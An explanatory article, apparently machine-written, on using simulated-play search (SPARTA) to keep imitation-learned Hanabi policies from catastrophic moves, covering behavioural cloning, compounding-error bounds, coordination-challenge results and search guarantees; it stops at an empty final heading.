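# Planning on top of imitation-learned policies to avoid catastrophic moves in cooperative games

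## Hanabi and policies learned from human play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The players share a single score, so they do well only if they understand one another. AI researchers use the game to study how a program might work with people it has never met. One way to build such a program is to train a neural network to predict human players' moves. This produces an imitation policy, which gives each possible move in a situation a probability, ideally the probability that a person would make it.

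Suppose a two-player game stands at 18 points with one life left, and all five colour stacks are past the 2s. The partner, perhaps only to pass the turn, gives a hint about a 2 in the policy's hand, which no longer fits on any stack. Suppose also that the human games used for training contain almost no hints of this kind, and that a fresh hint on a single new card nearly always meant "play this" in those games. The policy plays the 2, so the team loses its last life and its score drops from 18 to 0. The same policy may predict human moves very well on ordinary turns.

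Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, argued that looking ahead can catch mistakes like this one. After a sequence of play that its training hardly covered, a network can choose an arbitrarily bad move. But the most damaging moves tend to do their damage quickly, so simulating a few steps of play is often enough to expose them. A program that simulates the consequences of each candidate move can therefore avoid the disasters and otherwise stay close to its learned policy. One step would be enough to expose the mistake with the doomed 2. In other cases, the program has to guess the hidden cards and the partner's replies, and the argument holds only to the extent that those guesses are accurate.

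### The rules of the two-player game

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Both players hold five cards facing outwards, so only their partner can see them. Together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and each card they add earns a point. The maximum score is 25, although some shuffles make it impossible to reach (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*).

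On each turn, a player makes one of 20 possible moves: play one of five cards, discard one of five cards, name one of five colours to the partner, or name one of five ranks. A hint must identify every card in the partner's hand that has the named colour or rank. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the same 20 moves and adds that the rules forbid "empty" hints, which name a colour or rank that the partner does not hold.

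The team starts with eight hint tokens. Each hint uses one, and discarding a card or completing a stack returns one. Players cannot give a hint when no tokens are left, or discard while the team has all eight. They may play a card they know nothing about, but if it is not the next one in its colour, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one last turn after someone draws the final card.

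Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, however much it has built, but researchers have not always scored games this way. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, which proposed the game as an AI benchmark, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) noted that much earlier work let failed teams keep their points. Some recent work still does, including *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 language models of the 2025 generation. The best of those models averaged about 15 points, against more than 20 for expert human players. Such scores are hard to compare with scores under the published rules, and they hide most of the damage done by a catastrophic move. Hu and colleagues gave failed teams a score of zero.

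### Why hints need conventions

Bard and colleagues conclude that Hanabi players have too few hints to describe the cards in full, even though one hint can mark several cards at once. They calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and up to four from completed stacks. The team wants to play 25 cards, and naming the colour and rank of each one separately would take 50 hints.

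Players infer more than a hint states by asking why their partner gave it. If the first hint of a game is "red" and it marks one card, the receiver knows for certain only that the card is red. But the partner would have little reason to spend a token on that hint so early unless the card were playable, so the receiver infers that it is the red 1 and plays it. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners reason this way in their first game.

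More elaborate inferences depend on a convention, a shared understanding of what a move tells the partner. Different communities of players use different conventions. Those written by the H-Group, which are common on the playing site hanab.live, distinguish hints to play a card from hints not to discard one. According to the group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint that touches the oldest unhinted card is about that card, and otherwise it is about the leftmost newly marked one. A player on another site, Board Game Arena, explains in the forum thread *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play* that colour hints do not work that way there. The same "red" hint can therefore point two players to different cards. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi* states that the site has no single set convention and warns that a game in which people mix conventions is doomed. Hu and colleagues took their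 human games from Board Game Arena.

Programs that learn without human data invent their own conventions. The usual method is self-play, in which one policy fills every seat and learns by playing with itself. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, mention Hanabi programs that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable, which no person would guess. Bard and colleagues found that separate training runs of one algorithm produced incompatible conventions. In one run a colour hint meant that the partner could probably discard the fourth card, while in another the choice of colour told the partner which card to play. The two-player agents they selected scored 20 or more with copies of themselves but far less with one another, and some scored almost nothing. A high self-play score is therefore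 weak evidence that a program can play with people, and human games are an obvious place to learn human conventions.

### The formal model

Researchers describe Hanabi as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decision process" means that the game moves from state to state as players act, and "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the move. The state consists of both hands, the stacks, the discards, the tokens and the order of the remaining deck. "Partially observable" means that each player sees only part of the state, and "decentralised" means that each player chooses their own moves based on their own view. All players receive the same reward.

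Because the current view of the table leaves out so much information, a player's choice should depend on the whole history τ, which is everything that player has seen and everything all players have done so far. Two positions with identical cards can call for different moves if the hints that led to them differed. A policy π gives the probability π(a | τ) of making move a after history τ. The partner, whether human or program, also has a policy. Nobody can write down a human partner's policy, so a program has to work with an estimate.

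The value Q(τ, a) is the score the team can still expect if the player makes move a now and everyone follows a stated policy afterwards, averaged over the possible hidden cards. A value can be negative because the team loses every point already earned if it loses its third life. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the range in Hanabi as −25 to 25 in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Playing the 2 in the game described above has a value of exactly −18. Two sensible moves usually differ by a point or less, so a catastrophic move has a far lower value than the rest.

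### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is the standard way to train an imitation policy. Hu and colleagues had about 240,000 two-player games and trained on 235,000 of them, without filtering out weak play. The training games averaged 15.88 points. Each game provides two sequences of examples, one per seat, and each example pairs a history with the move the human then made. The network takes the history as input and outputs a probability for every move.

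Training adjusts the network to make the human moves as probable as possible. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the loss for one example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrated move:

loss = −ln π(a | τ)

If the network gave the human's move a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters to reduce the average loss over all examples. The policy that Hu and colleagues trained this way ranked the human's actual move first 63.63% of the time in games it had not seen. Perfect prediction is impossible because two players often make different reasonable moves in the same position.

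This loss does not include the game's score. It penalizes the network as much for giving too little probability to one of two harmless discards as for giving too little to the one move that would have saved the game. The loss is also averaged only over histories that people reached, so training does not directly constrain what the network does in unfamiliar ones.

A program can pick moves from a trained policy by sampling, which means drawing a move at random according to the policy's probabilities, or by always taking the most likely move. Jacob and colleagues tried both with one imitation policy for Hanabi in self-play. Sampling averaged 8.81 points, and always taking the most likely move averaged 19.72.

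Much of that gap comes from rare bad moves, which sampling will eventually pick. Human two-player games on hanab.live last about 65 moves. If a policy gave failed plays a combined probability of 5% on every turn, a team that sampled its moves would average more than three failed plays in a game of that length, and three are enough to lose all the team's points. Taking the most likely move avoids blunders that only a minority of players would make in a given position, which also explains how a policy can score 19.72 after learning from games that averaged 15.88.

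Policies cloned from much stronger players still fail disastrously in some games. Dizdarević and colleagues trained on about 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, with an average score of 23.09. Two versions of the cloned policy then each played 5,000 games with themselves, always choosing the most likely move. One version scored zero in 11.4% of its games and the other in 17.7%. The lowest score in the human data was 1, though this may partly reflect how the games were collected. With three players and less than half as many training games, the two cloned policies scored zero in 66.0% and 75.8% of their games.

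### Best responses

Even without such failures, an imitation policy would be a limited partner, because it copies average play, mistakes included, and does not compute which moves would help the person in the other seat. Carroll and colleagues proposed using the cloned policy as a stand-in for the human partner instead. They fixed it in one seat and trained a second policy in the other by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase the score. For the second policy, the fixed partner is part of the environment, like the shuffle of the deck, so training produces a best response to the imitation policy, though in practice only an approximate one.

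Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, with about 16 recorded human games per kitchen layout. Their test partners were policies cloned from separate human games. Programs trained by self-play had trouble matching even the plain imitation policy with these partners, and the best response did better than they did. The pattern was the same but weaker in games with real people. In Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues trained programs on a public set of only 1,858 two-player games and tested them with human-like policies built from the much larger collection. The imitation policy averaged 2.12 points, and the best response to an imitation policy averaged 19.41.

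A best response can overfit to its training partner. Hu and colleagues trained one against their cloned policy, and the pair averaged 23.19 points. This was surprisingly high, since the cloned policy averages 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself. They suspected that the best response was exploiting quirks of the network. For example, it might have found odd moves that made this partner play slightly better but would only confuse a person. A best response also trains only on the histories that arise with its partner, and games with real people will reach different ones. Hu and colleagues therefore trained another best response against a stronger model of human play, with a penalty for straying from human moves, and added simulated play to this policy for their games with people.

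## Histories the training data does not cover

Within a turn or two, almost every game of Hanabi reaches a sequence of cards and moves that does not appear in the training data. This is usually harmless, because cloned policies predict human moves well in games they were not trained on. A much smaller set of histories causes problems, and discussions of the subject often conflate three properties that are worth separating.

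### New, improbable and undetermined

Exact novelty is the weakest of the three. Hu and colleagues trained on 235,000 games of about 65 moves each, or roughly 15 million decisions. With up to 20 moves available each turn, there are up to 20^10 (about 10^13) ten-move sequences. Even if every recorded decision had come after a different sequence, the data would cover about one in 670,000. This comparison overstates the gap because many of those sequences are illegal or absurd, but it also leaves out the cards. Before the first move, there are already about nine million possible arrangements of the partner's five cards.

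A network can handle histories missing from its training data because it learns patterns that many histories share. Researchers can also build in some of this sharing. Dizdarević and colleagues randomly shuffled the five colours during training, so one recorded game could stand for up to 120 equivalent ones. A hint that people never gave in red may then be common in the shuffled data because they often gave it in blue.

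Low probability is a stronger property, but it needs a careful definition. A history's probability is the product of the probabilities of the deal and of every move so far, so all long histories are improbable. If each human move had a probability of 0.6, a particular run of 65 moves would have a probability of about 4 × 10^−15. A history is unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution" in the research literature, if its probability under the training data is zero or is low compared with that of other histories of the same length. The hint about the doomed 2 leads to such a history.

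An unfamiliar history is dangerous when the training data do not determine what to do. Otherwise, the learned patterns may still fit it and cause no trouble. Suppose a player's partner has just marked one new card. The player could follow a rule of always playing the card, or of playing it unless the hint shows that it can no longer fit on any stack. If nobody in the training games ever hinted a useless card in this way, both rules predict every recorded move equally well. They first disagree when the partner hints the useless 2 with one life left, and the rule of always playing the card loses the game.

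More data of the same kind would not help to choose between the two rules. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) make the general point in *Learning When to Stop* that if the situations in use never overlap with those in the demonstrations, even unlimited demonstrations cannot determine what the expert would have done. The network's architecture and chance details of its training determine which rule it ends up closer to. A researcher can therefore estimate from the data how improbable a history is, but has to test the network to find out whether it generalises to that history.

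### Why training leaves these moves open

The average loss in behavioural cloning can be written as a sum over histories:

average loss = −Σ_τ d(τ) Σ_a h(a | τ) ln π(a | τ)

Here d(τ) is the share of training examples with history τ, and h(a | τ) is the share of those examples in which the person made move a. If d(τ) is zero, the term for that history is zero, so the loss is the same whether the policy π makes a move there that saves the game or one that loses it. If d(τ) is tiny, predicting the human moves at that history correctly lowers the loss very little.

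A standard cloned policy cannot abstain when it meets a history missing from its training data. Its move probabilities always sum to 1, so some move always ranks highest. The same parameters serve all histories, so the network's output for an unfamiliar one is a side effect of fitting the familiar ones. Many of these moves will be fine, but nothing guarantees a limit on how bad a move can be.

One odd move can affect many later decisions. Dizdarević and colleagues built their clones as recurrent networks, which keep a list of numbers as a memory of the game and update it after every move:

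m_t = f(m_{t−1}, o_t)

The policy computes its move from the memory m_t and the current view of the table. Each new memory depends on the previous one and the latest observation o_t. After a strange move, the memory may take values that never arose in training, and those values affect all later memories. Two turns later, the stacks and hands may be ordinary again while the network's input is still unusual.

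Dizdarević and colleagues argue that memory also lets their policies adjust, after an unexpected move, to a partner who follows a different convention. This seems right in principle, but a network can learn such adjustments only from games in which partners follow different conventions, and all of their human games came from players who follow the H-Group's conventions.

### Blunders with other causes

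A clone can also blunder in a history that the training data covers well, because the people it imitates blundered there. Better coverage would not fix this and would, if anything, make the clone copy the blunders more faithfully. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert who makes a random error with a fixed probability on each turn. They proved that a learner who has only recordings of this expert and wants to match the expert's error-free play may need a number of games that grows exponentially with the length of the game. This is plausible because few long games are error-free. If one move in ten is an error, only about one 65-move game in 940 has none.

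Sampling also causes blunders because it sometimes picks moves to which the network assigns low probability. Always choosing the most probable move prevents these blunders, but it doesn't help in histories where the most probable move is itself a blunder.

These causes are hard to tell apart in a record of play, partly because each can lead to another. A copied human error or an unlucky sample can take the game into a history that people rarely reach, and the next bad move may then occur because the training data does not cover that history.

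### How games reach unfamiliar histories

An imitation-learned policy most directly reaches histories its training data does not cover through its own mistakes. Suppose a clone discards a card that its partner has just marked as playable. People seldom do this, so both players face a history with few precedents in the data. If the partner is a copy of the same network, both players are likely to be unreliable at the same time.

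A competent partner who follows other conventions can have the same effect. Each hint may make sense in the community where that person learned the game, but the sequence of hints may still be almost absent from the training data.

Best responses can also lead to histories outside the training data, because they can pick up odd habits from a cloned partner. Hu and colleagues note that people who encounter such habits may abandon their own routines, or even quit because their partner seems to make no sense. If they keep playing, the game moves further from anything in the best response's training.

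Theory gives a reason to expect the second player to make coverage harder. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) constructed a game with only three states in which no amount of expert data is enough. The second player's first move leads either to a harmless state or to a contest that a sound second player would avoid, so expert games contain no examples of the contest. A clone of the first player has nothing to copy there, and an opponent who enters the contest anyway can exploit the clone. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) adds that a coverage condition of this kind remains necessary even if the learner knows how each move changes the state.

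Freihaut and colleagues proved their result for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A Hanabi partner has no reason to exploit anyone, but an unfamiliar partner can still reach the uncovered state by accident. Pure imitation ignores the score, but a Hanabi program can also know the scoring rules and use them to work out that some moves are ruinous.

### The T²ε bound

How much can a small error rate cost over a whole game? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classic answer. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and an expert who always makes the same move in the same situation. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the clone chooses a different move from the expert in situations that the expert reaches. If J is the expected total cost, then

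J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The proof follows the game up to the clone's first departure from the expert's moves. Until then the clone has met only situations that the expert also reaches, so the error rate from the training distribution applies. Write ε_t for that rate at step t. The probability that the first departure happens at step t is at most ε_t. After it, the training data offer no guarantee, so the proof assumes the worst, which is a cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onwards. That is never more than T, and so

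extra cost ≤ Σ_t ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ_t ε_t = T × Tε = T²ε

The growth is proportional to T² because there are up to T opportunities to go wrong, and a single error can spoil up to T steps. Researchers call this compounding error.

Errors can compound even in simple tasks, not only in the worst case allowed by the proof. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. During training, the previous item is always correct. In use, the learner receives its own last output, so an error persists until a second error reverses it. With an error rate of 1% over 65 steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.65 if errors did not spread. The formula for this example gives about 14.6, and the general bound allows 42.

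Hanabi needs a different version of the bound, because a team can never lose more than 25 points, however many bad moves follow the first. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a bound for total scores between 0 and R that grows as R × T × ε. For Hanabi, with ε at 1%, the bound is about 16 points.

Policies cloned from human players depart from the recorded move far more often than that. The policy of Hu and colleagues failed to match the recorded move about 36% of the time. At that error rate the bound is useless, because it permits a loss of roughly 590 points in a game with a maximum score of 25. It is this loose because it treats every departure as a possible disaster, while most departures in Hanabi swap one reasonable move for another. The bound also assumes an expert who always makes the same choice in a given situation, but the human data comes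 from many people, who can choose differently.

A second theorem from Ross and colleagues accounts for how much harm a single wrong move can do. Suppose that a wrong move loses at most u points if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If ε is now the error rate in the situations that the clone itself reaches, the clone loses at most uTε more points than the expert. In Hanabi u is small on most turns, since the team can recover from a clumsy hint or a poor discard. With one life left, however, a failed play loses every point the team has scored. Failed plays accumulate under the rules, and the third loses all the points although the first loses none, so a team can collapse even if its error rate never rises during the game. Collapsed games in the experiments therefore do not alone prove that one error made the next more likely.

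### What later theory changed

For more than a decade, the T² growth supported the view that behavioural cloning is inherently fragile in long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that it need not be. For a deterministic expert, they bounded how far the learner falls short of the expert by a quantity on the order of R ln|Π| / n, which does not include the length of the game. Here n is the number of recorded games and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from.

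The improvement comes from the logarithmic loss. The sum of −ln π(a | τ) over a game is the negative logarithm of the joint probability of the expert's moves in that game. Minimising it fits the distribution of whole games, and with enough games the clone rarely leaves the expert's path. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the gap between clone and expert did not grow with the length of the task. The older bound remains correct for a given per-step error rate, but the estimate of how well cloning can do with a given number of games has changed.

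The new guarantee requires the set of available policies to include the expert's, a condition that Hanabi clones probably fail. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that dependence on length returns when this condition fails. In their worst cases, even a training method improved to withstand this problem does worse than the best available policy by a factor proportional to the number of steps, if the method adds up a separate loss for each step. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, conclude that a learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere needs to interact with the environment. A Hanabi clone has to represent many people of different skill, some of whom may know their partner's habits from earlier games that the recorded history leaves out.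 A single network is unlikely to capture all of that exactly.

Error can be even worse in robotics. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a lower bound on error that grows as 2^T for policies that use only the current state. Hanabi's capped score rules out such growth, and recurrent clones also use the past. Theory therefore leaves both outcomes open for Hanabi, and experiments are needed to measure how often clones collapse.

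### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

The largest body of evidence comes from the Challenge that Dizdarević and colleagues set up in 2025 to measure how well programs play Hanabi with human-like strangers. For this project, the researchers trained the clones described earlier on hanab.live games, two for each number of players. They used 101,096 two-player games, containing about 6.6 million moves, and 46,525 three-player games. They then trained each clone further by reinforcement learning in self-play, over five billion steps. This training rewarded a high score and penalised move probabilities that differed from the original clone's, with a weight λ between 0.1 and 0.3. The four resulting policies, called human proxies, serve as the test partners.

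Each policy played 5,000 games with copies of itself. In the table below, the clones' mean scores are calculated from the reported improvements. The last column divides each mean by the share of games with nonzero scores.

| Policy | Zero-score games: clone → proxy | Mean score: clone → proxy | Mean of the other games: clone → proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, first | 11.42% → 0.10% | 19.6 → 22.55 | 22.1 → 22.6 |
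| Two players, second | 17.70% → 0.04% | 19.0 → 22.97 | 23.1 → 23.0 |
| Three players, first | 75.82% → 0.34% | 5.2 → 20.88 | 21.4 → 21.0 |
| Three players, second | 66.02% → 0.20% | 7.3 → 21.21 | 21.5 → 21.3 |

The last column shows that when the clones avoid losing all their lives, they score almost as well as the people they copy, who averaged 23.09 with two players and 22.94 with three. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from games that end at zero, and further training raises the average almost entirely by removing those games. Although the clones may survive mainly on the easier deals, the pattern fits a policy that plays well until something goes badly wrong, not one that is slightly worse on every turn.

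The same split appears when clones play with proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues found median scores well above the means in the three-player games, especially when two clones joined one proxy, and describe teams that either coordinate very well or fail completely. The mean alone doesn't show this split, because a team can average 11 by scoring 22 in half its games and 0 in the other half.

Entrants to the Challenge receive only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, with 1,000 of each for training. They then play 1,000 games with the proxies in each setting, through a server that keeps the proxies' parameters private. An optional second task measures how well a program predicts human moves in hidden games, where a lower loss means better prediction. The first leaderboard, from 2025, was as follows.

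| Method | Two players: mean / median | Three players: mean / median | Prediction loss, two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 / 22 | – | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 / 20 | 11.89 / 12 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 / 16 | 11.55 / 6 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.91 / 19 | 12.87 / 18 | 7.81 |
| Clone with further training near human play | 12.76 / 15 | 14.03 / 16 | 0.96 |
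| Self-play alone | 10.16 / 14 | 6.34 / 0 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 / 0 | 14.62 / 18 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 / 0 | 14.38 / 18 | – |
| Clone | 2.12 / 0 | 3.31 / 0 | 0.86 |
| *Full data:* human proxies | 22.76 / 23 | 20.86 / 21 | 0.54 |
| *Full data:* best response to a clone | 22.59 / 23 | 18.80 / 19 | 5.00 |

Off-belief learning, other-play and fictitious co-play use no human games. Off-belief learning trains a policy to avoid relying on arbitrary conventions. Other-play stops a policy from making arbitrary choices between equivalent options, such as two colours. Fictitious co-play trains one policy to do well with a varied population of other policies. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 that played only 100 games, so its rows are weak evidence of what current models can do.

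Among the entries limited to the small data set, the plain clone predicts human moves best and scores worst. Its median score is zero, so it lost everything in at least half of its games. The best response to a clone scores far more but is much worse at predicting human moves. A policy's accuracy in histories that people reach is therefore a poor guide to how it performs when its own moves affect which histories arise. Using the full data set raised the best response's score from 19.41 to 22.59 with two players and from 11.89 to 18.80 with three.

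The proxies are models, and Dizdarević and colleagues say tests with people are still needed. There is decent evidence, though, that the proxies resemble the players on hanab.live. The two-player proxies rank the human move first 63% of the time, give hints about as often as people do, and followed the H-Group's conventions on 88% of moves in one game the researchers annotated.

### Is the cause really a lack of coverage?

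Further training took the policy through a vast number of histories that the human games do not contain, and it also introduced a reward for points, which cloning ignores. A policy that had learned to lose lives in familiar histories would also improve once losing them lowered its reward. We would therefore expect either better coverage or the reward to reduce the number of zero-score games, as happened here.

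The best evidence for coverage comes from Dizdarević and colleagues, who varied λ, the weight on the penalty for departing from the clone. They started from a new two-player clone that averaged 19.53 in self-play and ranked the human move first in 67.4% of test decisions. After further training at λ = 0.70, the policy ranked the human move first in 66.8%, with almost the same prediction loss. It scored zero in 113 of 5,000 games (2.3%), compared with 11.4% for the earlier clone, which had a nearly identical average to the new one. Two policies can therefore behave almost identically in histories that people reach and still differ greatly in how often they score zero. At λ = 0.20 the policy never scored zero, and its accuracy was 63.4%. With no penalty it also avoided zeros, but its accuracy fell to 32.7% and it coordinated poorly with the clone.

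This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the further training could have corrected a few rare but damaging moves in familiar histories without changing overall accuracy much. A difference of 0.6 percentage points in accuracy is about 0.4 moves per 65-move game. Only a minority of games end in collapse, and preventing one failed play is enough to save such a game.

The three-life rule can fully explain another result that looks like strong evidence of compounding, without any effect of unfamiliar histories. Dizdarević and colleagues found that one three-player clone averaged 7.19 with two copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. Suppose each clone makes failed plays at a constant average rate, whatever has happened before, and proxies make hardly any. Three clones would need to make about 3.4 failed plays per game between them to lose 66% of their games. A single clone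 with two proxies would make about 1.1, and the team would lose roughly 11% of its games. If the surviving games average about 21 points, the team's mean would be close to 19, almost exactly the observed score.

A direct test would record each failed play and the probability of the history before it. If coverage is the main cause, failed plays should cluster in improbable histories and become rarer when people supply the correct moves for those histories, even without any reward for points. If failed plays are just as common in ordinary histories, the cause is more the human moves in the data, or a loss that treats a ruinous move like any other.

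## Choosing a move by simulated play

Search means choosing a move by simulating what might follow it. In Hanabi, this requires the rules of the game, a model of how the partner plays, and an estimate of the hidden cards.

Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, introduced the standard search of this kind for Hanabi. They called it SPARTA, short for Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents. It starts from a blueprint policy, which tells every player what to do in every situation and which all players know in advance. In the simplest version one player searches and the others follow the blueprint. On each of their turns, the searcher goes through these steps:

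1. Update the belief, which gives a probability to every hand the searcher might be holding.
2. Draw one hand at random from the belief.
3. For each legal move, simulate making that move with this hand, then let all players follow the blueprint to the end of the game. Record the final score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and average the scores for each move.
5. Make the move with the highest average if it beats the blueprint's move by more than 0.05 points. Otherwise make the blueprint's move.

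The search compares alternatives only for the current move. The simulated games run to the end, but all later moves, including the searcher's own, come from the blueprint.

### Working out the hidden cards

The belief starts from a count of the cards the searcher cannot see. If both copies of the blue 4 are on the table or in the partner's hand, the searcher cannot be holding one. A hint then rules out every hand that does not match it.

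The partner's moves carry further information because the partner can see the searcher's cards. The search uses Bayes' rule to extract it:

new b(c) ∝ b(c) × π(m | c)

Here b(c) is the probability that the searcher holds hand c, and π(m | c) is the probability that the partner would make the observed move m on seeing that hand. The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose three hands are equally likely and the partner discards. If the blueprint would discard on seeing the first or third hand but give a hint on seeing the second, the probability of the second hand drops to zero and the probabilities of the other two rise to one half each.

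SPARTA assumes a deterministic blueprint, so π(m | c) is always 0 or 1, and each move by the partner either rules out a possible hand or leaves it on the list. The program can store the whole list because a two-player game has at most about 10 million possible hands. But it must work out what the blueprint would have done for each remaining hand, which takes a lot of computation early in the game.

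### The value of a move

For each move a, the search estimates the value Q(τ, a), with the blueprint as the policy that everyone follows afterwards:

Q(τ, a) = Σ_c b(c | τ) × E[R | c, a]

R is the number of points the players have yet to score, and E[R | c, a] is its average over the possible orders of the deck if the searcher holds hand c and makes move a. A program can compare final scores instead, since adding the points already scored raises every move's value by the same amount.

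A move's average score in the simulated games includes the harm done by confusing the partner. If an odd hint would lead the blueprint partner to play the wrong card, that mistake happens in the simulated games and lowers the hint's average. This estimate of the harm is correct only if the real partner would respond as the simulated one does.

To save time, Lerer and colleagues gave every move at least 100 rollouts and then dropped any move whose average was more than two standard deviations below the best. Together with the 0.05 threshold, this cut the number of rollouts tenfold. A game with one searcher still took about 150,000 rollouts and two hours on one processor core when the blueprint was SmartBot, a hand-written program.

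### A blunder with one life left

Suppose the team has 18 points and one life left, and the game has reached a history that the training data hardly covers. The imitation policy gives a probability of 0.90 to playing a certain card and 0.02 to discarding it. In the hands sampled from the belief, the card is playable 30% of the time. When the play succeeds, the simulated games end with 21 points on average. When it fails, the team loses its last life and scores zero. After a discard, the games end with 20 points on average. The expected final scores are:

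play: 0.3 × 21 + 0.7 × 0 = 6.3

discard: 20

Playing is worth −11.7 future points and discarding is worth 2, so the search discards. Playing would be better only if the card were playable in more than 20/21 (about 95%) of the sampled hands.

The policy's 0.90 is the predicted probability that a person would play the card, not the probability that the card fits. The two tend to agree in familiar histories because people mostly play cards that fit. In an unfamiliar history, the prediction can be badly wrong while the card count is still correct. SPARTA does not use the 0.90 when comparing the moves' values, so it would also abandon a common human move for a rare one that scored 0.06 points more. Jacob and colleagues ran SPARTA with an imitation policy as its blueprint and added a penalty for deviating from that policy.

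Very few rollouts are enough to catch a mistake this large. The two moves are 13.7 points apart, so the search can prefer playing only if it overrates playing or underrates discarding by at least 6.85 points. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of independent, bounded random numbers is far from its expected value. With 100 rollouts per move and scores between 0 and 25, the chance of such an error is below one in a million. Reaching the same confidence for two moves only 0.05 points apart would take about 7.5 million rollouts per move.

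That calculation covers only sampling error. If the belief wrongly gave the card a 97% chance of being playable, playing it would appear to be worth 20.4 points, and the search would blunder however many rollouts it used.

### The guarantee and its proof

Lerer and colleagues proved that the search cannot lower the team's expected score, except by an error that shrinks as the number of rollouts grows:

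V(search) ≥ V(blueprint) − 2TΔ|A| / √N

V is the expected final score, T is the maximum number of turns, Δ is the range of possible scores, |A| is the number of possible moves and N is the number of rollouts per turn. Quadrupling N halves the error.

The proof begins with a single turn. Let a* be the move with the highest estimated value and a_b the blueprint's move. The estimate for a* is at least as high as the one for a_b, so a* can be worse in truth only if the search overrated it, underrated a_b, or both. This gives

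Q(τ, a*) ≥ Q(τ, a_b) − 2 × (largest estimation error)

Each move receives N/|A| rollouts, and the typical error of their average falls with the square root of the number of rollouts. The proof therefore bounds the largest error by Δ|A|/√N on average, so one turn of search lowers the team's score by at most 2Δ|A|/√N points on average.

The rest of the proof adds search one turn at a time. A team that searches on the first turn and then follows the blueprint is at most 2Δ|A|/√N points worse than a team that never searches. Adding search on the second turn can lower the score by at most the same amount again, and so on up to turn T. Each step works because search values a move on the assumption that the team follows the blueprint afterward, as the team in the comparison does.

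For realistic numbers of rollouts, the bound is far too loose to be useful. With 65 turns, a range of 25 points, 20 moves and 10,000 rollouts per turn, it permits a loss of 650 points. Reducing that to less than one point would take more than four billion rollouts per turn. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit, but only experiments can show how well it plays. The single-turn argument is much more useful for catastrophic moves, because the gap in value is so large that even rough estimates are enough to rule them out.

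The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- The partner follows the blueprint exactly, and the searcher knows the blueprint.
- The belief is correct. In SPARTA this follows from the first assumption, because the program tracks every possible hand.
- The simulator applies the real rules and plays every game to the end.
- Only one player searches, or else each player can reproduce the other's search.

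A human partner violates the first assumption, and therefore the second. Lerer and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume exact knowledge of the partner for robots in the same factory or self-driving cars from the same company. They left imperfect partner models to future work.

Even where all four hold, the guarantee is only relative to the blueprint, and only on average over many games. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, point out that this kind of search amounts to one step of policy iteration, which improves a policy by repeatedly switching to the moves with the highest values. If the blueprint is poor, one step can improve it and still leave the team with a poor policy.

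### When both players search

If both players search while each assumes that the other follows the blueprint, any move that departs from the blueprint misleads the other player, who may then rule out the true hand. Lerer and colleagues tested this with SmartBot, which averages 22.99 points without search. When the players needed no minimum expected gain to leave the blueprint, the average fell to about 14. Requiring a gain of 0.2 points raised it to 24.18, slightly below the 24.21 achieved when only one player searched.

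Lerer and colleagues also designed a sound version for two searchers, in which each player recomputes the other's search with the same random numbers. The searcher's choice depends on the partner's cards, which the partner cannot see, so the partner has to repeat the search for every hand they might hold. To limit the computation, the players agree on a maximum number of possible hands. Above that number, only one of them may search until later hints narrow the possibilities. With a limit of 10,000 hands, players could search on 86% of turns instead of 50%, but the team needed about 1,000 times as many rollouts.

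### What SPARTA added to trained policies

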